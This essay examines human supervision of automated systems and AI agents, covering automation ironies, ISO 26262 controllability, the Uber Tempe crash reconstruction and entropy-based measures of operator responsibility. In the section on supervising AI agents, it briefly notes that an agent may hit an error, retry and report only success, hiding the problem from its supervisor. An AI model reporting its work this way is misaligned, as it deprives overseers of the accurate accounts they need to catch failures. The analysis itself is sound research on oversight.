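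Jamieson and Skraaning later tested the idea with realistic plant tasks and did not find the expected loss. Defenders of the lumberjack effect replied that the study was not a proper test, objecting to its type of automation and its measure of situation awareness, and said it might have been too small to detect the effect. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support.

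Both sides may be partly right. Professional operators have years of training, colleagues in the room and displays designed for the job, any of which could protect them from the loss found in people who learned a task that morning. But Sarter and Woods tested professionals too and found large gaps. An employer therefore cannot assume that experienced staff are immune, and a court cannot use a meta-analysis to determine the size of the loss in a particular control room. Someone would have to measure it there, preferably by staging failures the operators do not expect.

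### Supervising AI agents

Partly automated cars make ordinary drivers supervisors of a machine. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, did a meta-analysis because earlier studies disagreed. The studies differed on whether drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and on whether it led to a poor level of mental workload or left workload about the same as in manual driving. The effects of supervision probably depend on the car, the road and the driver, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the cockpit findings to AI agents.

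Some people reasonably extend findings about automation to AI. The committee behind the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), which Endsley chaired, concluded from 30 years of research that people struggle to monitor complex automation, including AI, and expected this to continue even as AI became more capable. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which AI agents do the tasks and a person monitors them. Neither work tested whether people's predictions get worse over months of supervising agents, so it is worth checking which steps of Bainbridge's argument apply to AI agents.

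Operators who supervise software agents probably lose practice too. A programmer who only reviews code gets less practice at writing it, much as the worker at the tank does with the valve. Operators are also likely to miss cues if they read the agent's summary instead of its work. An agent that hits an error, tries something else and reports success has camouflaged the error in Bainbridge's sense, even if its summary is true.

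The half-hour limit on attention applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, so it fits software agents less well. An agent may produce more text than anyone can read, and its operator is more likely to skim that text than to stare at an unchanging screen. Operators can also often pause an agent for as long as they need to understand what it has done, which a pilot cannot do with an aircraft. The sudden demand to act may hardly arise with agents that work slowly and whose actions can be undone, but it does arise when an agent can delete a database in a second.

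The most worrying possibility is that growing trust makes an operator worse at predicting the system. In Schuff and colleagues' classifier experiment, people who trusted the system more predicted its behavior less accurately. This is only a hint, because the experiment was short and did not test supervision, and it is unclear whether trust caused the poorer predictions or the reverse.

One person may also supervise several agents. Suppose each agent delivers a result every 30 minutes, and properly checking a result takes 10 minutes. One person can keep up with three agents. With six, the operator must either skip half the results or spend only five minutes on each. If it also takes two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the operator cannot quite keep up with even three. Someone supervising several agents also always has something else to do, and Parasuraman and colleagues' participants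 became complacent when they had other tasks. The older findings may therefore apply more strongly to supervising six agents than to supervising one, even if all the agents are equally reliable.

### A duty that weakens the ability to fulfil it

A company that assigns someone to watch a machine and foresee its failures also takes away much of what that person would need to foresee them. This matters because, according to Porter and colleagues, a role duty should be achievable. An operator can watch the road for a while, as the operator in the Tempe crash was supposed to do, but probably cannot sense, after months of uneventful driving, that the software is about to misjudge a pedestrian.

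The operator's lapse may itself be quite foreseeable. Nobody can say exactly when a particular person's attention will drift, but employers have been able to read since at least 1983 that it will. Employers decide how long a shift lasts, how many machines each person watches and how often operators practise taking over. An employer who gets these wrong can predict that operators will miss failures more confidently than operators can predict the failures themselves.

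Operators may still have a duty to stay able to anticipate what the system will do, by practising when they can and saying so when they have lost track, but they need permission to fulfil it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators switching the process to manual. She does not say why the operators did this, and perhaps they were just bored, but it gave them practice they would need if the automation failed.

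## When a design may rely on the operator's foresight

If supervising a machine makes its behaviour harder to anticipate, engineers must be careful about relying on a supervisor. If they count a hazard as controlled because a person is watching, they can leave out an alarm or an automatic brake, and the operator has to make up for the omission. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly accept in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* that a person can serve as a safety function, but only if the engineers can argue that the person will perform it reliably. They think people often ignore or play down this step, and they warn against meeting every hazard with "It's ok, the operator will prevent that".

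### What the operator needs

Suppose a robot truck carries pallets around a warehouse while a supervisor watches on a screen, with a stop button to hand. The truck turns into an aisle where someone is kneeling. The supervisor will prevent an injury only if all of these are true:

- The screen shows the truck and the person, and the supervisor is looking at it.
- The supervisor realises that the truck will not stop by itself.
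- There is still time to press the button and for the truck to stop.
- The supervisor may stop the truck without asking anyone first.
- The button works.

The operator needs information, a usable mental model of the system, time, authority and the means to act. Foresight depends on the mental model. A supervisor who believes that an autonomous truck always stops for people may have a clear view of it approaching someone and do nothing.

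None of these conditions can make up for another, so the chance of avoiding harm is a product, in which each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(harm avoided) = P(information) × P(model) × P(time) × P(authority) × P(means)

If each of the five probabilities is 95%, their product is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For the product to reach 90%, each has to be about 98%. Five fairly reassuring probabilities can therefore make a poor safety argument, and the argument fails if any of them is zero.

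### How standards count the human

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, includes an explicit estimate of what the driver can do, called controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) quotes the standard's definition of controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". Assessors combine controllability with the severity of the possible harm and the vehicle's exposure to situations where it could occur. They then assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D demands the most from the developer. The table shows the level for a hazard that could kill people in everyday driving.

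| Class | Meaning | Drivers or others usually able to avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

The percentages come from an annex to the standard. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that even with this annex, assessors have to make many assumptions.

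Relying on the driver lets the developer tolerate more failures. The target for dangerous random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours at level D and less than one per 10 million at level C. If drivers avoid harm in 90% of level C failures, harm is no more frequent than the failures allowed at level D. If they avoid it in only 30%, harm could be seven times as frequent as that.

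The annex accepts a test in which all 20 drivers cope with the failure as support for a C2 rating. By the rule of three, such a result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 85% of such drivers would cope. Showing at least 90% would take 29 drivers, all of whom cope, and showing at least 99% would take 299.

The test also has to use people who have been supervising the automation. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the standard's driver as average, with standard training and in suitable condition. Someone who has watched a car drive itself for two hours may be in much less suitable condition than someone who has been steering. An assessor who took the percentage from people driving by hand would probably overestimate what a supervisor can do.

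One solution is to give the driver no credit for being able to prevent harm. The same paper predicts that the controllability rating will rise to C3 for cars that can drive without constant supervision, since the person inside may be unable to control them at all. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) likewise predicts that more automation will move some systems to stricter levels. For vehicles without a crew, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls controllability "potentially problematic", and EE World Online reports that automated vehicles are leading people to reconsider its definition.

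Shinde and colleagues would keep the idea of avoiding harm but apply it differently, assessing the system's own ability to fall back to a safe state and whether people outside the vehicle can anticipate its behaviour. The second test would cover the worker putting out cones on Highway 101, whom a driver-centred standard tends to leave out. But it would be a mistake to let a developer relax other safeguards because bystanders can probably guess what a car will do, since they have had no training and never agreed to supervise it.

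The US Department of Defense takes a different approach in MIL-STD-882E (issued in 2012, amended in 2023), which sorts software into five control categories. Category 1 software controls hazardous hardware when nobody can detect a problem and intervene in time. In category 2, either an independent safeguard has time to intervene or the software displays information that an operator must act on immediately. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards. Category 4 software only influences decisions, and category 5 software does not affect safety.

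For catastrophic hazards, categories 1 and 2 both require the strictest analysis and testing. Adding an operator who has to react at once therefore doesn't reduce the work required of a developer, which seems right. *Beyond Human Error*, a project outline from CRUSER, a research consortium at the Naval Postgraduate School, still describes current methods such as 882E as inadequate for human-machine teams and aims to improve a successor, 882F.

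### Seconds and metres

Time is the easiest condition to check, because engineers can calculate it. If a car travels at speed *v*, the person takes *t* seconds to start braking and the brakes slow the car at rate *a*, then the distance it needs is:

d = vt + v²/2a

American road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice something and react. A car moving at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) travels 50 metres in that time, then another 22 metres while braking hard at 9 metres per second squared, for a total of 72 metres. Each extra second before braking adds 20 metres.

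UN Regulation 157 gives the driver much longer. It covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, originally at up to 60 kilometres per hour and, since an amendment took effect in 2023, at up to 130. When such a car needs the driver, it issues a request and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it begins to stop. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. It then needs about another 160 metres to stop at the gentle braking rate the regulation sets for this manoeuvre.

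Ten seconds is enough for many drivers to take back control, but not all. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over in non-urgent conditions, some took more than 20 seconds. Drivers would presumably hurry if they saw danger, but they can take over badly when they do it fast. The regulation therefore requires the car to come to a stop if nobody responds. Whether the driver is liable during the handover is a separate legal question.

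This arrangement requires much less foresight from the driver, who has to respond to a request but does not have to work out that one is needed. The software has to detect the problem instead, so the arrangement fails when the software misses it.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 had no ten-second handover for emergencies. The table follows the NTSB reconstruction.

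| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down; no alert |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down; no alert |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down; no alert |
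| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency action | No alert; looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Began a plan to slow down gradually | An alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator steered | Began to steer |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no history of movement. The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do that.

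Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the design gave her no signal that it had begun. When the alarm sounded, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

Some of this was the software working as designed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that ISO 26262 concerns harm from malfunctioning behaviour, so a developer could follow it carefully and still miss a hazard created by the design. A companion standard, ISO 21448, now covers such hazards.

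The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had the authority and means to take over at any moment by braking or steering. She also had information available if she looked, since investigators found a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment the software detected her. Vasquez did not need to understand the software to know that she should brake for a person in the road.

The operator probably had enough time to stop, though not much. The car came out of a curve 74 metres and 3.9 seconds before impact. An attentive operator who took the full 2.5-second allowance to react would have stopped about two metres short, and one who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have stopped 22 metres short.

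But a supervisor, unlike a driver, must also decide whether the car is about to brake by itself. An operator who needed 2.5 seconds and then gave the software one more second to respond would have hit Herzberg at about 40 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the actual crash. The safety board's deadline for full braking, 1.9 seconds after the curve, is stricter than the formula's 2.6 seconds. The board seems to have subtracted the car's stopping time from the time to impact, which leaves a margin.

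By the time Vasquez looked up, about 18 metres remained. Even instant full braking would have needed about 20.

### Whether Uber could rely on her

Vasquez had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. The board found that her personal phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. But according to Newsday, her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone while the programme played on the passenger seat.

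Before the crash, Uber had evidence that its operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked the video from inside its cars. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. In autumn 2017 the company also replaced its two-person crews with single operators, which let it run more cars.

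Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement even if the driver did nothing. Its warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving an operator about 1.3 seconds to start braking, so the automatic braking offered more protection than the warning.

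In March 2019, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). When Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that without a second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

Both could be right, since an employer can foresee a lapse that is still the operator's fault. Vasquez's plea establishes that she did something wrong, but not that Uber was entitled to rely on her as a safeguard.

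### Putting the operator inside the system

An analysis that treats the operator as part of the environment can hide this problem, because an inattentive operator then counts as bad luck, like bad weather, rather than a defect in the system. Engineers who include the operator in the system need evidence that the operator will perform well, just as they do for the brakes.

Alexander and colleagues suggest analysing the machine and one responsible operator together, as a "Combined Autonomous System". Engineers can then hold the combined system to the same overall requirements as an equivalent crewed vehicle. They should start without any pure safety features, including an operator who is there only for safety, and add these where the analysis shows a need. In Tempe, this would have meant asking what the car would do with nobody in the driver's seat. It would sometimes have hit pedestrians crossing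 away from a crosswalk.

The paper also warns against counting the same safety margin twice. Removing the crew from an aircraft lowers the risk to life, and a designer can use that gain only once, for example to justify a less reliable component. Uber seems to have made a similar mistake with its operator. It switched off the Volvo's braking, delayed its own system's braking and removed the second crew member, and each decision relied on the same person in the driver's seat.

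Naming one responsible operator may lead investigators to look for only one person to blame. Alexander and colleagues would prefer a model of the whole system, in which everyone has responsibilities and limits, but they concede that few engineers know how to build one.

### Tracing authority and failures between partners

Another way to divide responsibility is to set explicit limits on what each part of a team may do without asking. Engineers have proposed doing this with 4D/RCS, a control architecture for unmanned vehicles that arranges people and machines in a hierarchy under a human leader. Each unit predicts the results of its options, ranks them and checks its choice against its "authorised power", the range of actions it may take alone. If no option is within that range, the unit does something safe and refers the problem up the hierarchy. Machine learning can be used to suggest options,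 but the final check should use fixed rules.

A home-care robot, for example, might be authorized to offer an approved medicine but not to force anyone to take it. If the patient refuses, the robot offers it again after five minutes, and after several refusals it alerts a health worker. An investigator could trace each action to the people who set the limit or to the person who approved an exception.

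The method makes responsibility clearer, but somebody still has to foresee where the limits belong. A rule that referred every predicted collision to the operator would have applied only 1.2 seconds before the Tempe crash, which was too late. A rule that slowed the car after two changes in the classification of a nearby object would have started slowing it 4.2 seconds before the crash. That rule is easy to think of in hindsight, but it would also have caused many unnecessary slowdowns. If the software had referred each one to the operator, she might have stopped paying attention to them.

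Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, look instead at each exchange between the partners. They draw the person and the machine as two loops, each of which observes, orients, decides and acts, and mark every point where one passes something to the other. At each point, they ask whether the person might misuse, abuse or ignore what the machine provides. They also ask six questions about the machine's output:

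- How often is it acceptable?
- Do its errors follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same output?
- Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- Does it take account of uncertainty, and report it?
- Does it get worse gradually near the edge of its operating conditions?

The analyst then traces each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In an imaginary example, an air traffic control assistant recommends a landing order. If small changes in the data keep changing the recommendation, a busy controller may start to ignore it or may accept it without understanding it.

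The fourth question would have been useful to ask about the Uber car. Small changes in the sensor data switched the classification, and each switch made the prediction of Herzberg's path worse by erasing the history the software needed. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In a simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Uber's engineers knew about the crash when they revised the software.

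Larwood and colleagues have not shown that their method finds failures that other methods miss. The method also lists possible failures without giving the probability of each, so engineers would still need tests to decide whether an operator can catch them.

Lawless (2022), in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, doubts that anyone can understand a team by breaking it into parts. He treats the Tempe crash as a failure of a two-member team and argues that machines must alert their partners when they detect a change that affects the team. This is a reasonable demand, but the Uber software did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so an alert at that moment would still have come too late for Vasquez.

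### What transparency can and cannot do

The most popular remedy is to show the operator more of what the machine is doing and why. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. The first plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

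Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest showed the basic plan, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the highest also added its projections and their uncertainty. Participants made better choices as transparency increased, and neither their response times nor their workload rose. But they were choosing between two plans the agent had proposed, which is much easier than noticing, unprompted, that a machine is about to fail.

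Koen van de Merwe and colleagues later reviewed 17 controlled experiments on transparency. They found a generally beneficial trend, but the effects on performance, workload and situation awareness varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the display integrated the extra information.

Transparency can also help people predict a machine without helping them catch its mistakes. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Participants were better at predicting the model's output when it was simple and they could see its workings. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An engineer might therefore wrongly conclude that operators who can predict a machine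 very well can also supervise it.

Transparency can also raise confidence without improving predictions, as the highlighted words did in Schuff and colleagues' experiment. Its main drawback is that it takes attention, which is already scarce in fast or crowded surroundings. A screen showing the Uber car's changing classifications would have given Vasquez another reason to look away from the road. A sound might have worked better, but only if it was rare enough for her to take it seriously.

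### Training, oversight and narrower machines

Training mainly improves the operator's mental model. Vasquez had completed a three-week programme in which operators practised scanning for pedestrians on a closed course with motorised dummies. She had also driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Knowing what to do about a pedestrian did not help her on the night of the crash because she was looking at a phone.

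Practice with unexpected failures would probably help operators more than lectures, but it takes time. Half a day a month is about 2.5% of a full-time job. For the 254 vehicle operators whom Uber employed in Tempe, that would have added up to about six full-time jobs. Practice would also prepare operators mainly for failures that the trainers had thought of.

Oversight deals with attention more directly. After the crash, Uber returned to two-person crews, limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. A second operator roughly doubles the wages for each car, and many people would dislike having a camera track their eyes all day. The camera also cannot detect whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it.

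The remaining option is to restrict the machine so that the operator has less to predict. When Uber resumed testing, it limited its cars to 25 miles per hour. With the same brakes and the same 2.5 seconds allowed for the operator to react, a car at that speed needs about 35 metres to stop, less than half the distance it needs at 45 miles per hour. A late reaction therefore does less harm, even if the operator predicts no more accurately.

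In exchange, Uber accepted a much less useful test. It confined its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the Tempe route was 11.2 miles long. But a company that cannot yet show that its operators will catch failures at 45 miles per hour has little justification for testing at that speed on a public road.

Restricting what a machine does can also help the people around it. Alexander and colleagues give the example of driving on the left in Britain. A car alone on the road would be just as safe on the right, but when there is traffic, the rule lets other people predict where the car will be. They think a machine can be "too clever and flexible to be safe", because people who share the road or the sky with it need to know what it will do. They caution that in military use, poor performance can also get people killed. A drone that always returns by the same route is easy for its own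 side to avoid, but the enemy can also shoot it down more easily.

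## Measuring how much of an outcome the operator caused

Engineers who count an operator as a safeguard assume that the operator's choices affect what happens. The causal test in Porter and colleagues' scheme can show whether an operator was a cause of an outcome, but not how large a part the operator played. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed measuring this with a score based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The score runs from 0, when the machine alone determines what happens, to 1, when the machine's output makes no difference.

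### Entropy and the operator's share

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has less, because someone who always guesses heads will usually be right, and a two-headed coin has none. The formula is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. For the 90% coin it gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

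Douer and Meyer define the operator's causal responsibility as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action the person and machine carry out together, Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. The score is the share of the uncertainty about Z that remains once the machine's measurements, analysis and selected action are known. Under the assumption that nothing else adds noise, all of the remaining uncertainty counts as the operator's contribution.

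If the machine is an alarm with two states and the operator always has the final say, the formula becomes simpler. With X for the operator's action and Y for the alarm:

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

(Some of the authors' later papers misprint the subtracted term as H(X).)

Suppose an alarm sounds half the time. The operator acts in 90% of cases when it sounds and does nothing in 90% of cases when it is silent. The operator then acts half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. Given the alarm's state, the operator's action is as uncertain as the 90% coin, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the share is 0.47/1, or 47%. The second version of the formula gives the same result. The four combinations of alarm and action have probabilities of 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%, so their joint entropy is 1.47 bits, and subtracting 1 bit for the alarm leaves 0.47.

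| How often the operator follows the alarm | Uncertainty left (bits) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

An operator who overrules the alarm in only one case in ten gets nearly half of the causal responsibility. This is because the score measures a share of uncertainty rather than of decisions, and occasional overrides make an operator much harder to predict.

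### When the machine is better than the operator

Douer and Meyer work out what share of responsibility an operator should have by imagining a person and a machine that both try to tell targets from harmless objects. Each one's readings for targets overlap with its readings for harmless objects. Sensitivity is the distance between the two average readings, in standard deviations. An unbiased detector with a sensitivity of 1 is right about 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 about 87%.

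Douer and Meyer prove that the share of an outcome caused by a rational operator falls as the machine's sensitivity rises, and rises with the operator's own sensitivity. In their example of an autonomous weapon, the share is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% if both have high sensitivity and 60% to 80% if both have low sensitivity, because advice from a machine with low sensitivity is of little use even to an operator with low sensitivity.

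These results apply when the operator and the designer agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. If they disagree strongly, the operator has reason to overrule even a very accurate machine. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, a large enough disagreement raises the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

### What people contributed and what they felt

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's ideal operator with real people in two experiments. In the first, 60 students played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items. The items were shown as rectangles, and the defective ones tended to be taller. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's classification of each item. For half of the students, the researchers made the heights of defective and intact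 items overlap more, which gave those students a sensitivity of 1 instead of 2.3. Each student judged 100 items with a poor classifier and 100 with a good one, and the first 50 in each set were mainly practice.

The theoretical share is what a rational person with the same sensitivity would contribute. The measured share comes from the students' actual choices. Felt responsibility is the average of three ratings the students gave, such as how far they had relied on the classifier, scored so that 7 means the most responsibility.

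| Student | Classifier | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model's predictions were least accurate for students who were poor at the task and had a good classifier. A rational person in their position would overrule the classifier on only about 1.6% of items, which would raise accuracy from about 87.5% to 87.8%. The students intervened far more often and so took on more causal responsibility, but mostly by making mistakes, and they performed worse than the classifier would have alone.

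The second experiment gave two good classifiers to 30 students who were poor at detecting defects themselves. One classifier weighted mistakes the same way as the students' scoring. The other put so much weight on avoiding missed defects that it also flagged 65% of the intact items. The students' theoretical share of the outcome was 12% with the first classifier and 73% with the second, and their measured shares were 43% and 85%. They again intervened too much with the first classifier, but correctly relied less on the second.

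Across the six group averages, the correlation between theoretical and measured shares was 0.98, and between measured and felt responsibility it was 0.94, so the model ranks these situations very well. But correlations can be high even when the levels are wrong, and 46% is far from 12%. Felt responsibility also depended more on how good people thought the classifier was than on what they had contributed. The participants were mostly engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback, so operators in real control rooms may behave differently.

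### A dairy control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor wrongly reports that a container is empty, and flushing it ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can go and look instead, but this takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels if the container really is empty.

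There are about 144 genuine alerts a day, so an alert is right 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty with 90% accuracy, which is too low to help much when the sensor is so reliable. Even if the operator thinks the container is full, there is a 99.775% chance that it is empty. Going to look would then waste about 748 shekels on average, whereas flushing would waste about 11. The best policy is therefore to flush every time. An operator who does so has a share of zero, as does one bound by a strict procedure to obey every alert.

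The researchers then asked one person in each of five roles at the factory to judge three imaginary cases. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert about a container that the shift manager had filled half an hour earlier, and the factory lost 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator thought the imaginary operator had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker all assigned him full or nearly full responsibility. In the second case, the milk had been in the container for some hours and the factory lost only 2,000 shekels. The supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager assigned partial responsibility.

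In the third case, the operator checked the alert and found that it was right. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay. An operator at this factory could therefore be blamed both for trusting an alert and for doubting one. The authors rightly call this evidence anecdotal, since there were only five respondents.

In the first case, the managers reasonably thought the operator should have called the shift manager. Calling about every alert would hardly be worthwhile, because false alerts cost an average of only about 1.3 shekels per alert. But a container usually lasts four hours, so anyone who knew that this one had been full half an hour earlier had a strong reason to doubt the alert. Going to look is worth the cost once the chance that the container still holds milk exceeds about 13%. The score of zero describes the operator's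 policy across all alerts, whereas the managers were judging one alert.

### Why observers assign more responsibility

Douer and colleagues compare the managers' judgments to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and neglect their situation. They write that the earlier laboratory study found a similar bias. But according to that study, participants rated another person's responsibility about the same as their own.

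In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) tested this more directly with 60 students in pairs. One student in each pair did the inspection task while the other watched. Both groups gave similar overall ratings of the human's responsibility. However, those doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limits, and those watching gave too little weight to the system's abilities.

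In a larger study, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a car that drives itself for a long time, suddenly signals the driver to take over, and crashes. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash. They still blamed the driver far more than the car or its manufacturer, and did not shift blame to either when the driver was less able to intervene. Whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had drifted into a daydream made no significant difference.

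These findings may reflect judgments about people's duties rather than a bias against humans. In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham found in *Who's to Blame?* that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether it was a person or a machine. Participants in the driving study may have thought that drivers have a duty to stay alert. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one, which also fits this explanation.

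Causal and attributed responsibility therefore differ partly because people are measuring different things. The dairy's staff rated how "responsible for the losses" the operator was, and they could easily have taken that to mean how far it was the operator's job to prevent them. A manager can therefore disagree with the ResQu score without being wrong about causation. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* likewise treats authority, duties, foreseeable consequences and chances to prevent an error as possible influences on judgments of responsibility.

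### Problems with the measure

The measured score alone cannot distinguish judgment from noise, because random behaviour also raises it. An operator who rolls a ten-sided die and overrules the alarm on every 1 gets the same 47% as one who overrules it equally often for excellent reasons. The theoretical score avoids this problem by assuming that the operator is rational, and comparing the two scores can expose pointless intervention, as it did with the students. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful distinction between the value of the information that an AI adds to what a person already knows and the distortion caused by how the person uses its advice.

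A low score can be misleading too. An operator who always does the opposite of what the alarm indicates scores zero, because anyone who knows the alarm's state can predict the action. A perfect inspector who works beside a perfect machine and never looks at it also scores zero, because the two always reach the same verdict. Douer and Meyer describe the score as the human's *unique* contribution, and this inspector makes none, since the machine would have supplied the same verdicts. But it would be strange to conclude that the machine caused the inspector's verdicts.

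The measure also leaves out the decision to use the machine, unless the model includes it. Suppose an autonomous weapon finds a target on half of all days and fires whenever a commander has given permission for that day. If the commander gives permission every day, whether the weapon finds a target fully determines whether it fires, and the commander's share is zero. If the commander gives permission on half the days, chosen by coin toss, the share rises to 62%. Yet the commander who always gives permission is surely no less responsible for the attacks. Adding the decision to the model doesn't solve this, because a choice that never varies has no entropy.

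Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, deal with this better by treating deployment as an action and comparing it with an alternative. If people make mistakes in 4% of cases when working alone and 6% when working with an AI, they blame deployment for the extra two percentage points, and discount that figure if the AI saves money or effort.

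Their rules for single mistakes are less convincing. If the AI refers a case to a person who gets it wrong, and who would also have got it wrong without the AI, the rules make the person responsible. This seems harsh if nobody could have got the case right. If the AI does not refer the case, the rules make the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism jointly responsible, although an AI cannot have duties to answer for.

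Averaging can also hide a rare but decisive choice by the operator. Suppose an operator follows an alarm in all but one case in 10,000, and in that case overrules it and causes a disaster. The operator's average share is about 0.15%, even though the operator alone decided on the action that mattered. The formula also requires stable probabilities, which may change as operators learn, tire or gradually stop paying attention. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this and suggest recalculating the score at different times and checking how sensitive it is to the assumptions. That would help with slow changes, but a rare emergency may never provide enough data.

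Finally, the model does not account for time. Douer and Meyer give the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it, because both have the same information and the final say. The difference is large if the operator has one second to decide, because doing nothing prevents the attack in the first case and allows it in the second. Douer and Meyer list time pressure as a subject for future work.

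### Judging a single event

Douer and Meyer agree that their average cannot show who caused a single accident. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), they therefore proposed two other measures for cases in which the person made the final choice. These estimate how much of the information behind the decision came from the person and how reasonable the action was, given that information.

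The first measure compares three estimates of the probability that, say, an object is a target. One uses only the machine's information, one uses only the person's, and one combines them correctly. If D is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the person's share is:

D(combined, machine only) / [D(combined, machine only) + D(combined, person only)]

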